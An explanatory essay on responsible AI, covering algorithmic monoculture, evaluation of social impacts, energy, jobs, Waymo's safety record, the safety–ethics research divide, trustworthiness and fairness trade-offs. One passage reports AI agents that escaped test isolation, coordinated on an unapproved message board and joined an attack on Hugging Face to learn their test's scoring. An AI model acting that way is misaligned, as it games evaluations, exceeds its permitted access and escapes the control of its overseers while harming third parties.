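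The reply is convincing about total unemployment, and somewhat more so because it comes from Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper. The simulations by Kim and colleagues also suggest that a shared model has some benefits. The people hired got employers they liked better because they had several offers to choose from, and sending 30 applications instead of one gave less of an advantage. A shared model is also easier to check for discrimination than dozens of separate ones.

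But the argument depends on scarcity. Card payments aren't scarce, so when every bank refuses the same honest shopper, no other shopper gains. Nor does anyone gain a place when a shared filter wrongly blocks someone's emails. Even in hiring, it may matter who is left out. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year, since a good one would consider new qualifications and recent work. Their doubt is reasonable for a good algorithm, but less so for one that rarely receives new information about the people it rejected.

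Hedden and Raghavan themselves think the most compelling objection concerns learning. If every employer uses the same algorithm and it underrates a type of candidate, nobody hires those candidates, so nobody finds out that the algorithm was wrong. In their simulations, separate groups that each learned from their own experience were better than a single group that shared everything at discovering the better of two options.

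Later theory has made monoculture look less dangerous to the quality of hires. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that, when firms freely choose whether to share an algorithm, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. Losing half the value would be serious, but they add that the loss is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

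### Three levels of evaluation

Evaluators have to look beyond the software to find harms like these. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes three levels of evaluation, using misinformation as the example.

An evaluation at the capability level measures how often a system produces false statements. An evaluation at the human interaction level studies whether people believe them, which may depend on who is using the system, for what, and whether the output carries a warning. An evaluation at the systemic impact level studies whether public knowledge or trust in the media suffers, which also depends on factors outside the system, such as whether the country has trusted fact-checkers. A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. For example, people may stop checking a chatbot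 that is nearly always right, so its rare errors could spread further.

A developer can test capability before release with a set of questions and study interaction through experiments with users, but systemic impact usually becomes measurable only after many people have adopted the system. Until then, evaluators must rely on forecasts or on experience with similar technologies. Weidinger and colleagues give monoculture as an example of an effect that appears only at the systemic level. When they collected the existing evaluations of generative AI in October 2023, most tested capability, and three quarters covered only text.

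Irene Solaiman and colleagues published a different classification in the same year. It has seven categories that an evaluator can assess in a model before anyone puts it to a particular use:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

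The model also has effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality, employment, and the concentration of authority. These effects depend on how people use it.

### Which impacts get evaluated

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the seven categories to examine who evaluates which impacts. (Solaiman advised on the study and co-wrote it.) The researchers collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each for detail, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

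Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The developers' average is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown of release reports, in which universities score highest at 0.77 and industry scores 0.56, but the gap is large either way. Part of the gap arises because the researchers searched for outside studies that evaluated one of the seven impacts, but counted a developer's release report even if it evaluated none.

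The differences between categories may therefore tell us more. These are average scores for some well-known developers' release reports:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
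| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Only 8% of the release reports included any information about data and moderation workers. Reporting on environmental impact has declined, from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, although the earlier figure covers only four models. Developers used to report this impact, so difficulty can't fully explain the decline. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Another said that companies often evaluate social impacts only when doing so helps sell the product or directly affects the business, or when regulation forces them to.

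Outsiders can measure some of the impacts that a developer doesn't report. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used or what it paid the people who labelled its data. A developer's failure to report an impact therefore does the most damage when outsiders can't measure it.

The scores measure how fully an organisation reported an evaluation, so a detailed account of a poor test could still get a 3. More importantly, Reuel and colleagues left effects on society out of their study because those depend on deployment. The "labour" category covers data workers and moderators, not whether AI takes people's jobs. Of the seven categories, environmental cost comes closest to societal harm in Smuha's sense.

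### Energy

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Both figures include data centres that store photographs and process card payments, so AI accounts for only part of each. Data centres also cluster in a few places, where they can strain the grid even though their share of global electricity use is small.

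Google researchers calculated in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. At that rate, someone who sent ten prompts a day would use less than one kilowatt-hour a year. Even a billion prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, a tiny fraction of what data centres use.

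The figure is too limited to show that AI's energy use is trivial. It leaves out the training of models and the production of images and video. Because it is a median, it also does not show how much energy the heaviest requests use, and an AI agent that works for hours may use far more than a short question. Google did not publish the number of prompts, so nobody outside the company could calculate the total.

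The harm from electricity use depends partly on emissions, which vary with how the local grid generates its power. A data center's location can be hard to find out, and one person Reuel and colleagues interviewed complained that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center". As a reasonable example of responsible practice, Stanford HAI describes a company that measures the energy and water its large training runs use, publishes the results, and trains its models when the grid is relatively clean.

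### Work

Studies of AI's effect on jobs seem to conflict. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The first version, from August 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Experienced workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar fall. The comparison accounted for changes that affected a whole firm at once, but other changes may have affected young programmers in particular, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

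Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and linked their answers to official records. They found no significant effect of the chatbots on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

Both studies may be right. The Danish one mainly followed people who already had jobs, while the American one found its effect among people at the start of their careers, whose jobs a firm can cut by not hiring. Danish employers may also have reacted differently. Neither study covers 2026, and AI systems have become much better at doing whole tasks by themselves, so the small effects in Denmark are weak evidence about the present.

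These measurements are at the level Weidinger and colleagues call systemic impact, and no developer could have made them by testing its own model. A graduate who doesn't get an interview can't tell whether AI was a factor. Smuha's definition of harm requires the setback to be wrongful, so it is also unclear when lost jobs count. Technology has always replaced some work, and consumers may gain from lower prices. Much depends on whether anyone helps the people who lose out, which is mostly up to governments.

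### Responsibility for a share of a harm

An AI company accused of using up the electricity supply or closing off careers to the young can answer that it is one of many, that its own contribution made no noticeable difference, and that rivals would take over its customers if it stopped. According to Kommerskollegium, regulators face the same difficulty because effects that build up gradually across a population are hard to link to a specific actor or a breach of the law. Stanford HAI notes that it is also unclear whether developers or their customers should be accountable, because ownership is ill-defined.

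The same defence would excuse every factory on a polluted river, even though together they polluted it. Environmental law therefore gives each factory duties that don't depend on proof that its own waste caused harm. Smuha proposes the same approach for AI, in which developers and deployers would have to meet standards under public supervision.

How much one firm can be expected to do depends on the harm. Energy use is easy to divide because a company can measure its own consumption and take responsibility for it. With shared screening software, the vendor is the obvious party to hold responsible. Pymetrics could follow applicants across employers and change its models, while a single employer could do neither. Damage to public trust is the hardest to divide because no one can tell how much of it each party caused. For that harm, we can reasonably ask a company only to give researchers data,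 avoid obvious contributions to the damage, and support rules that also bind its competitors.

The point about rivals is partly right, because a company that gives up a profitable practice loses money and achieves little if others take it over. Similarly, neither of Kleinberg and Raghavan's two firms gains by abandoning the shared algorithm alone. This is a good argument for common rules, and it makes lobbying against them harder to defend, but it doesn't excuse a company from measuring its effects.

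Companies may also try to pass responsibility on to their users. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* compares this with the emphasis on personal lifestyle in climate change debates, and argues that it hides systemic failures. The energy figures support the comparison. Giving up ten short prompts a day would save almost nothing, whereas a company's choice of where to put a data centre could affect a whole region's power supply.

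### Who may judge what is good for society

A company that accepts its share of responsibility still has to decide which effects are bad and how much harm is tolerable, though nobody elected it to do so. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024) points out that a small group of private companies is competing to build general-purpose AI that could greatly serve or harm the public interest. Their managers answer to investors, so they are likely to conclude that what is good for society also increases sales. Even sincere managers have no special authority on questions such as how many junior jobs a country should give up for cheaper software.

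On the other hand, a company can't avoid such judgements, because releasing a product that may affect millions of people is already a decision about what risk society should bear, even if nobody at the company thinks of it that way. The company often knows about effects before the government does. Governments can also be wrong or oppressive, as in the earlier example of a law requiring the police to track a peaceful opposition. When the US defence department demanded models without restrictive usage policies in its January 2026 memorandum, it in effect told companies to leave such judgements to the state.

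A company needs less authority to refuse to take part in something than to impose it on everyone else. Refusing to build a tracking system leaves the public roughly where it was, but releasing a product with wide effects changes the lives of people who had no say. This distinction applies in many cases, though it is less clear when a company is so large that its refusal deprives people of something they depend on. Companies can also collect and publish evidence about their effects without deciding how society should weigh those effects.

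Smuha recommends modelling this weighing on environmental law. A public body that wanted to use AI in its decisions would first have to publish an assessment of the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and anyone could comment on it. An independent agency would monitor what happened afterwards. Any member of society could challenge a decision made without these steps and would not have to prove personal harm. Smuha would also consider public participation for private systems that have in practice become part of public life, which might include a fraud detector shared by most of a country's banks.

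The main difficulty is measuring these harms. An environmental agency can test a river for mercury, but no comparable test exists for damage to the rule of law. Smuha suggests breaking such interests into parts that people can assess, as existing indices of the rule of law do. Whoever chooses the parts will have considerable influence over the result, which is a good reason to make that choice in public.

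## Safe and trustworthy as descriptions of outcomes

Most definitions of responsible AI include the word "safe", often next to "trustworthy". Both words describe how a system turns out, whereas "responsible" describes what people do. A company can release a dangerous car despite being careful, or a safe one through luck. Engineers have long had a method for deciding when a product causes too many injuries, which are much easier to count than damage to the rule of law. That method helps to explain the word "safe".

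### Risk within an accepted level

International standards for product safety define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A safe product may therefore still hurt somebody, as long as its risk stays within a level people accept. William Lowrance pointed out in his 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk* that this makes safety partly a value judgement. Scientists can measure a risk but not whether it is acceptable, so two people may agree on how large a product's risk is and still disagree about whether the product is safe.

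Anyone who calls a system safe has to specify a hazard, a measure of exposure and a standard of comparison. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a wrongful refusal by the bank's fraud detector that leaves a customer unable to pay. Exposure is the number of chances for that harm to occur, here the number of honest payments the detector scored. If the detector wrongly refuses 500 payments in a month, its error rate is 5% out of 10,000 honest payments but 0.005% out of ten million. The standard of comparison might be the error rate of the staff who used to review payments by hand.

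### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis have the best data of this kind for any AI system that can kill people. Waymo, their largest operator in the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes over those miles, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
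|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance. The reduction was 96% for collisions at junctions and 48% for rear-end collisions.

The result depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo calculated this rate from police records for the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raised the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would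 be about 74% instead of 82%, but the comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that this leaves fewer people in the car to be hurt, which can make the injury rate look artificially low. This probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain why Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, since a car without passengers is just as dangerous to pedestrians.

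The company has an obvious interest in these figures, but it publishes the underlying data, and a journal published an earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result by another method. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reviewed reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and in 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin their crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

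IIHS could not do the same for Waymo's competitors. It counted 50 comparable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but neither company had published its mileage. Ten crashes could be a good or bad record, depending on how far the cars drove.

### Which drivers to compare with

The average human driver is a fairly low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo uses it to show how its cars change safety on today's roads. Some of the company's other research uses a tougher standard, an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition.

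The right standard depends on the decision. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare Waymo with the drivers it would replace, including drunk drivers. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi needs a comparison with taxi drivers, but Waymo says there are no adequate public data on them. Sataua (2026) interviewed Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

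Before releasing each version of its software, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough. It bases this decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. It later checks the argument against its crash record, but it doesn't claim that the record settles whether the cars are safe enough.

### What crash rates leave out

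On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reported that the department called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit, then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

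The crash statistics and the ban are compatible. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so it can't show how the cars compare with people there. The regulator was also judging a hazard, something that could cause harm, while the company was reporting harm that had occurred. Three harmless trips through a construction site are weak evidence that such trips are safe. Even if one in three injured somebody, three in a row would end without an injury about 30% of the time.

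Waymo had already recalled about 4,000 cars in the spring after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gave two possible causes. The software could fail to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the department found that its cars kept entering construction zones.

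A human driver who misses a closure sign makes a single mistake, but thousands of Waymo's cars share the same software and can make that mistake on the same night. An average over past miles doesn't show how bad such a night could be or who bears the risk. Even if total injuries fall, road workers might face more danger from these cars than from human drivers, without getting the benefit of a ride.

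Reimer also pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the record partly describes versions that no longer exist. Starting a new record for each version would take a long time, because a version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash before Waymo could be 95% confident that it was better than the human average of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles.

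A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may do great harm without crashing. California's newer rules therefore let officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a company whose cars enter such an area may have its permit restricted or suspended.

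The crash record still matters. Avoiding more than 800 injury crashes is a large benefit, and the ban does some harm itself if passengers now make the same freeway trips with human drivers. But a regulator that waited for the injury rate to rise before acting would leave road workers at risk until enough people had been hurt to raise it.

### Risks with no record

Waiting for data is even less acceptable when the possible harm is catastrophic. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could help someone kill huge numbers of people, or that AI systems could permanently escape human control. The extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, is called existential risk. People can describe these hazards, but there is no past rate to measure and no agreed level of risk to compare it with.

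The working definition of responsible AI includes making systems safe, so it covers these risks. A company that tested its model for bias but never asked whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon would not have made a serious attempt at safety. The disagreement is over how much attention such risks deserve.

Some argue that catastrophic risks deserve a lot of attention because their severity can outweigh their low probability. A one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone alive means an average of more than 800,000 deaths. Critics usually reply that nobody knows whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in ten billion, and that anyone can justify almost any expense by multiplying a guess by eight billion. That is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. When a hazard has no past cases to study, the sensible response is to look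 for smaller failures of the same kind, as California's regulator did with the construction zones.

One such failure was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, over which California is suing OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored.

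An ethicist could complete checks for fairness and privacy without asking whether the agents might break out of their test environment and attack another company. The incident was far from a catastrophe and does not show how likely one is. But AI agents did act together outside their developer's control, a possibility that critics could until recently dismiss as speculation.

### Two groups of researchers

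People who study such failures and people who study discrimination mostly publish separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used lists of typical terms to classify 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 (9.5%) used both.

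They then studied who wrote papers with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers on the same side. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% of the same authors were "mixed", meaning that their work used terms from both lists. The two figures would be consistent if the 83.1% excluded collaborations with mixed authors, but then it would overstate the division.

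Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two sides depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the way academics collaborate in general. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. This comparison is a better indication of distance, and it shows a division that is real but more moderate than the 88.1% figure suggests.

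Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide between AI ethics and AI safety research partly to two objections. Ethics researchers complain that work on unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalized groups. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to implement.

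The first objection depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. Sometimes they do, as when the British government excluded bias from its AI institute's remit but kept some risks posed by the models themselves. At other times the same work serves both purposes. A technique for finding out why a model gave a certain answer could reveal that it was discriminating or deceiving its developers. The second objection is a fair criticism of some ethics research, but it also applies to safety work, since "keep the system under human control" is too vague for an engineer to act on.

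Roytburg and Miller propose remedies including tests that measure fairness and resistance to misuse together, and conference tracks that require technical and social researchers to write papers jointly. They also argue that a truly safe system must be just. That claim is too strong if "safe" means that risk stays within an accepted level, because a surveillance system could be very unlikely to injure anyone and still be unjust.

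### The case for a broader idea of safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue against treating AI safety as mainly a project to prevent human extinction. In their view, this drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about the field, and leads people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched academic databases in November 2023 and reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The papers covered eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system makes mistakes because its data contain errors or unusual cases. The others, from most to least common, were a lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control over a system's behaviour, dangerous trial and error during learning, deliberate attacks, changes in the data over time,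 and undesirable behaviour, which includes the problem of designing an agent that lets people correct it. They conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary engineering of aircraft, medicines and computer networks, and should be open to people with many different motives.

The review's method favours this conclusion. The search covered papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the standard term for a system that copes with noisy data. It also left out online forums and most unpublished papers, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review therefore shows that a lot of ordinary safety research exists, but not what share of the field it makes up.

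The practical argument is stronger, and people on the other side had already made a version of it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) pointed out that many principles relevant to existential risk have "concrete, present-day analogues in safety and ethics". In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied hazard analysis, a standard engineering method, to catastrophic AI risks. A company that reports near misses, limits what its software can do and tests it under attack is better prepared for both kinds of failure.

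Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for a broader safety field, which is a smaller change than merging safety with ethics. A merger doesn't seem necessary, because responsible AI can cover both subjects without the same people studying them, just as a bank employs both fraud investigators and accountants. It does need someone with the authority to stop a release over either a safety problem or an ethical one.

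### Trust and deserving it

Trust is an attitude towards somebody or something, and trustworthiness is the property of deserving that attitude. Often one is present without the other. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe evidently trusted software that could not handle a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, while plenty of people would refuse to ride in a Waymo however good its crash record. A company can increase trust in a car by advertising, but it can make the car more trustworthy only by changing the car or how people operate it.

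For this reason, more trust is not always better. Reimer told Sataua that companies should be open about what their cars can't do, including how often remote staff have to help them. This might put some passengers off, but the rest would have a better idea of when to rely on the car.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a more basic objection to the idea of trustworthy AI. He belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines on the subject, and in 2019 he called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the usual argument for this position:

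1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or respects its moral obligations to those who trust it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems can't be trustworthy.

On this view, AI systems can't be untrustworthy either, because it makes no sense to ask whether something like a fraud detector deserves trust.

The first premise comes from a common distinction between trust and reliance. People rely on something, such as a seat belt, when they act on the assumption that it will do a certain thing. According to the philosopher Annette Baier, trust also requires an assumption of goodwill. Someone whose seat belt fails may be angry, but hasn't been betrayed by the seat belt.

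Other philosophers reject that premise and base trust on evidence of performance. In one version, a doctor who uses medical AI trusts it once she stops checking whether it works and simply relies on it. This makes trust in AI possible, but leaves little difference between a trustworthy system and a reliable one. It also makes trust look dangerous, because the operator in Tempe had stopped checking too. Defenders of this version partly address the problem by distinguishing simple trust from trust accompanied by a belief that it is justified.

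Metzinger's objection still holds for AI agents, at least for now. The second premise was easier to accept in 2023 than it is now, when investigators discuss the apparent motives of agents. But a motive to get a good score is not goodwill towards anybody, and it is even less clear that an agent can have moral obligations.

Zanotti and colleagues reply that trust in AI and trust between people differ but have a common core. They agree with Metzinger that present AI systems lack motives and obligations, but they don't conclude that the term "trustworthy AI" is meaningless. They use it to draw attention to the moral choices in how people design and use a system, which the word "reliable" leaves out. For example, the health algorithm reliably predicted patients' costs, but it did not deserve the trust of hospitals that wanted to find their sickest patients.

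This reply justifies keeping the term, but if a system is trustworthy because people made good choices about it, then much of the trust belongs to those people. Metzinger could accept the reply and still say that it would be clearer to talk about trustworthy companies. His wording would be better for the shopper, who can't judge the bank's software but may know how the bank has treated her before.

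### The European and American lists

The EU expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019, give trustworthy AI three components. It should be lawful, ethical in the sense of respecting ethical principles and values, and robust, both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. The group considered each component necessary but not sufficient, although its guidelines deal mainly with ethics and robustness.

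The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a more technical approach in its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

| NIST's characteristic | What it could mean for the fraud detector |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It catches fraud, and still does so when people's spending habits change |
| Safe | It doesn't leave a traveller unable to pay for medicine |
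| Secure and resilient | Thieves can't tamper with it, and payments continue if it breaks down |
| Accountable and transparent | The bank discloses that it uses the software, and somebody answers for the results |
| Explainable and interpretable | Staff can find out how it reached a score and what the score means |
| Privacy-enhanced | Nobody can use it to find out what a customer buys |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It doesn't refuse honest customers from one group far more often than others |

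NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics, so a detector that flags payments at random would not count as trustworthy. The main gap in NIST's list is that it doesn't cover the system's purpose. The police system for tracking a peaceful opposition party could have most of these characteristics, and they would make it more harmful. The European list covers this objection under "ethical", but it doesn't resolve the conflict between "lawful" and "ethical" when the law requires the tracking.

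The EU's AI Act, the law that followed the guidelines, takes a narrower approach. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in a 2024 article that the Act treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. The Act sorts systems by risk, bans a few uses, and imposes requirements on high-risk systems. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Since safety means risk within an accepted level, the Act in effect treats a safe system as a trustworthy one.

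Laux and colleagues object that this view of trust is too simple, especially where public bodies use AI. Whether citizens trust a welfare office's software depends partly on whether they trust the office. A family that the office once falsely accused of fraud has good reason to be suspicious, even if the new software meets every requirement. The EU may also persuade people to trust AI that doesn't deserve it, or fail to win their trust for AI that does.

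The criticism is right about the concept, but it doesn't show that the Act regulates the wrong thing. Legislators can limit risk but can't order an office to deserve its clients' trust, so the mistake is to promise that trust will result. The Act also lets developers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, so the people who bear the risk may have no say in whether it is acceptable.

### When one property costs another

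NIST warns organisations against working through lists like these one item at a time, and experiments show that improving one property can weaken others. Stanford HAI describes a 2024 study in which Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained models to analyse photographs of faces, using four sets of images. They tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness separately, and measured the effect on the others. Adding random noise during training improved privacy on all four sets, but it made the models less fair, less explainable and less accurate. Accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points.

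The technique, differential privacy, is meant to prevent anyone from learning about an individual by studying the finished model. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of training data that are identical except for one person's record. A training method M satisfies the basic form of differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, so the result reveals almost nothing about whether that person was included. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can affect the model during training, then adding enough noise to hide the remaining effect.

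A simpler calculation than training a model shows why this reduces accuracy, and for whom. Suppose two hospitals each want to publish the share of their patients who have a disease, with ε set at 0.1. At the large hospital, which has 10,000 patients, one patient can change the share by only 0.01 percentage points, so noise averaging about 0.1 percentage points is enough to hide any patient. At the small hospital, which has 100, one patient can change the share by a whole percentage point, so the noise has to average about ten points. If the true figure is 20%, the large hospital will publish something very close to it, while the small one might easily publish 10% or 30%.

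The same thing happened in a 2025 study by Wasif and colleagues, which Stanford HAI also summarizes. The study simulated federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data. Stronger privacy protection on brain scans reduced the model's accuracy at identifying Alzheimer's disease by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data did worse, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%.

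Small groups within one dataset have the same problem as small hospitals. If only a few of the bank's customers are nurses who shop at four in the morning, the noise may hide the evidence that such payments are honest. The model then applies patterns learned from other customers and declines the nurses' cards. Adding privacy can therefore make the model less fair. This is hard to avoid because the method limits how much any small group of people can influence the model.

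Some conflicts are easier to reduce. Kemmerzell and Schreiner also tried to make their models more robust by training them on more varied versions of the images. This improved accuracy and explainability too, with only small losses in privacy and fairness. In the Alzheimer's study, two methods that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable, but needed two to three times as much computing power. An organisation can therefore sometimes protect privacy by spending more on computing instead of accepting more missed diagnoses. These models were specialised, and the figures would differ for other systems, but noise hurts small groups most for a mathematical reason that also applies to large models.

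Someone still has to decide how many missed diagnoses to accept in exchange for stronger privacy. A hospital's privacy officer might choose strong protection because a leak would be the officer's failure, while a missed diagnosis would look like bad luck. The patients of the small hospital have the most at stake, because they are the easiest to identify without the noise and the most likely to go undiagnosed with it.

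## Why principles alone do not tell practitioners what to do

A hospital weighing privacy against missed diagnoses will find privacy and the prevention of harm in almost any list of AI principles, but no guidance on how much of one to give up for the other. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 such lists, most of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

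The 84 lists had a lot in common. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them, and some were rare, such as sustainability (14) and solidarity (6).

These counts make the agreement look greater than it was, because the researchers had to group related words. Their fairness category included freedom from bias, diversity, accessibility and the chance to challenge a decision, so a company that promised unbiased software and one that promised appeals both counted as supporting fairness. Jobin and colleagues stressed how much the documents differed on what each principle meant. On transparency, some called for organisations to publish source code, while others called for them to disclose that they were using AI, which a bank could do with one line in its terms and conditions.

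### A dispute about fairness

People who accept the same principle can still disagree about a decision, as they did over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white defendants. The software's maker replied, also correctly, that the rating meant about the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten defendants rated higher risk did reoffend, whether they were Black or white.

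A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose the software rates 1,000 defendants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Other defendants rated high risk | 200 | 80 |
| Share of those rated high risk who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40% | 10% |

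The software rates the same share of reoffenders as high-risk in both groups, and a high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get that rating in group A as in group B.

Better engineering can't fully remove the conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 that these quantities depend on each other:

F = T × (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p)

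Suppose software rates people's risk of reoffending, and one group reoffends at a higher rate than another. If the software catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its high-risk ratings are correct equally often in both, then the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly rates high risk has to differ between the groups, unless every high-risk rating is correct. A developer who wants to make that share equal must either catch a smaller share of reoffenders in one group or let high-risk ratings be correct more often in one group than in the other.

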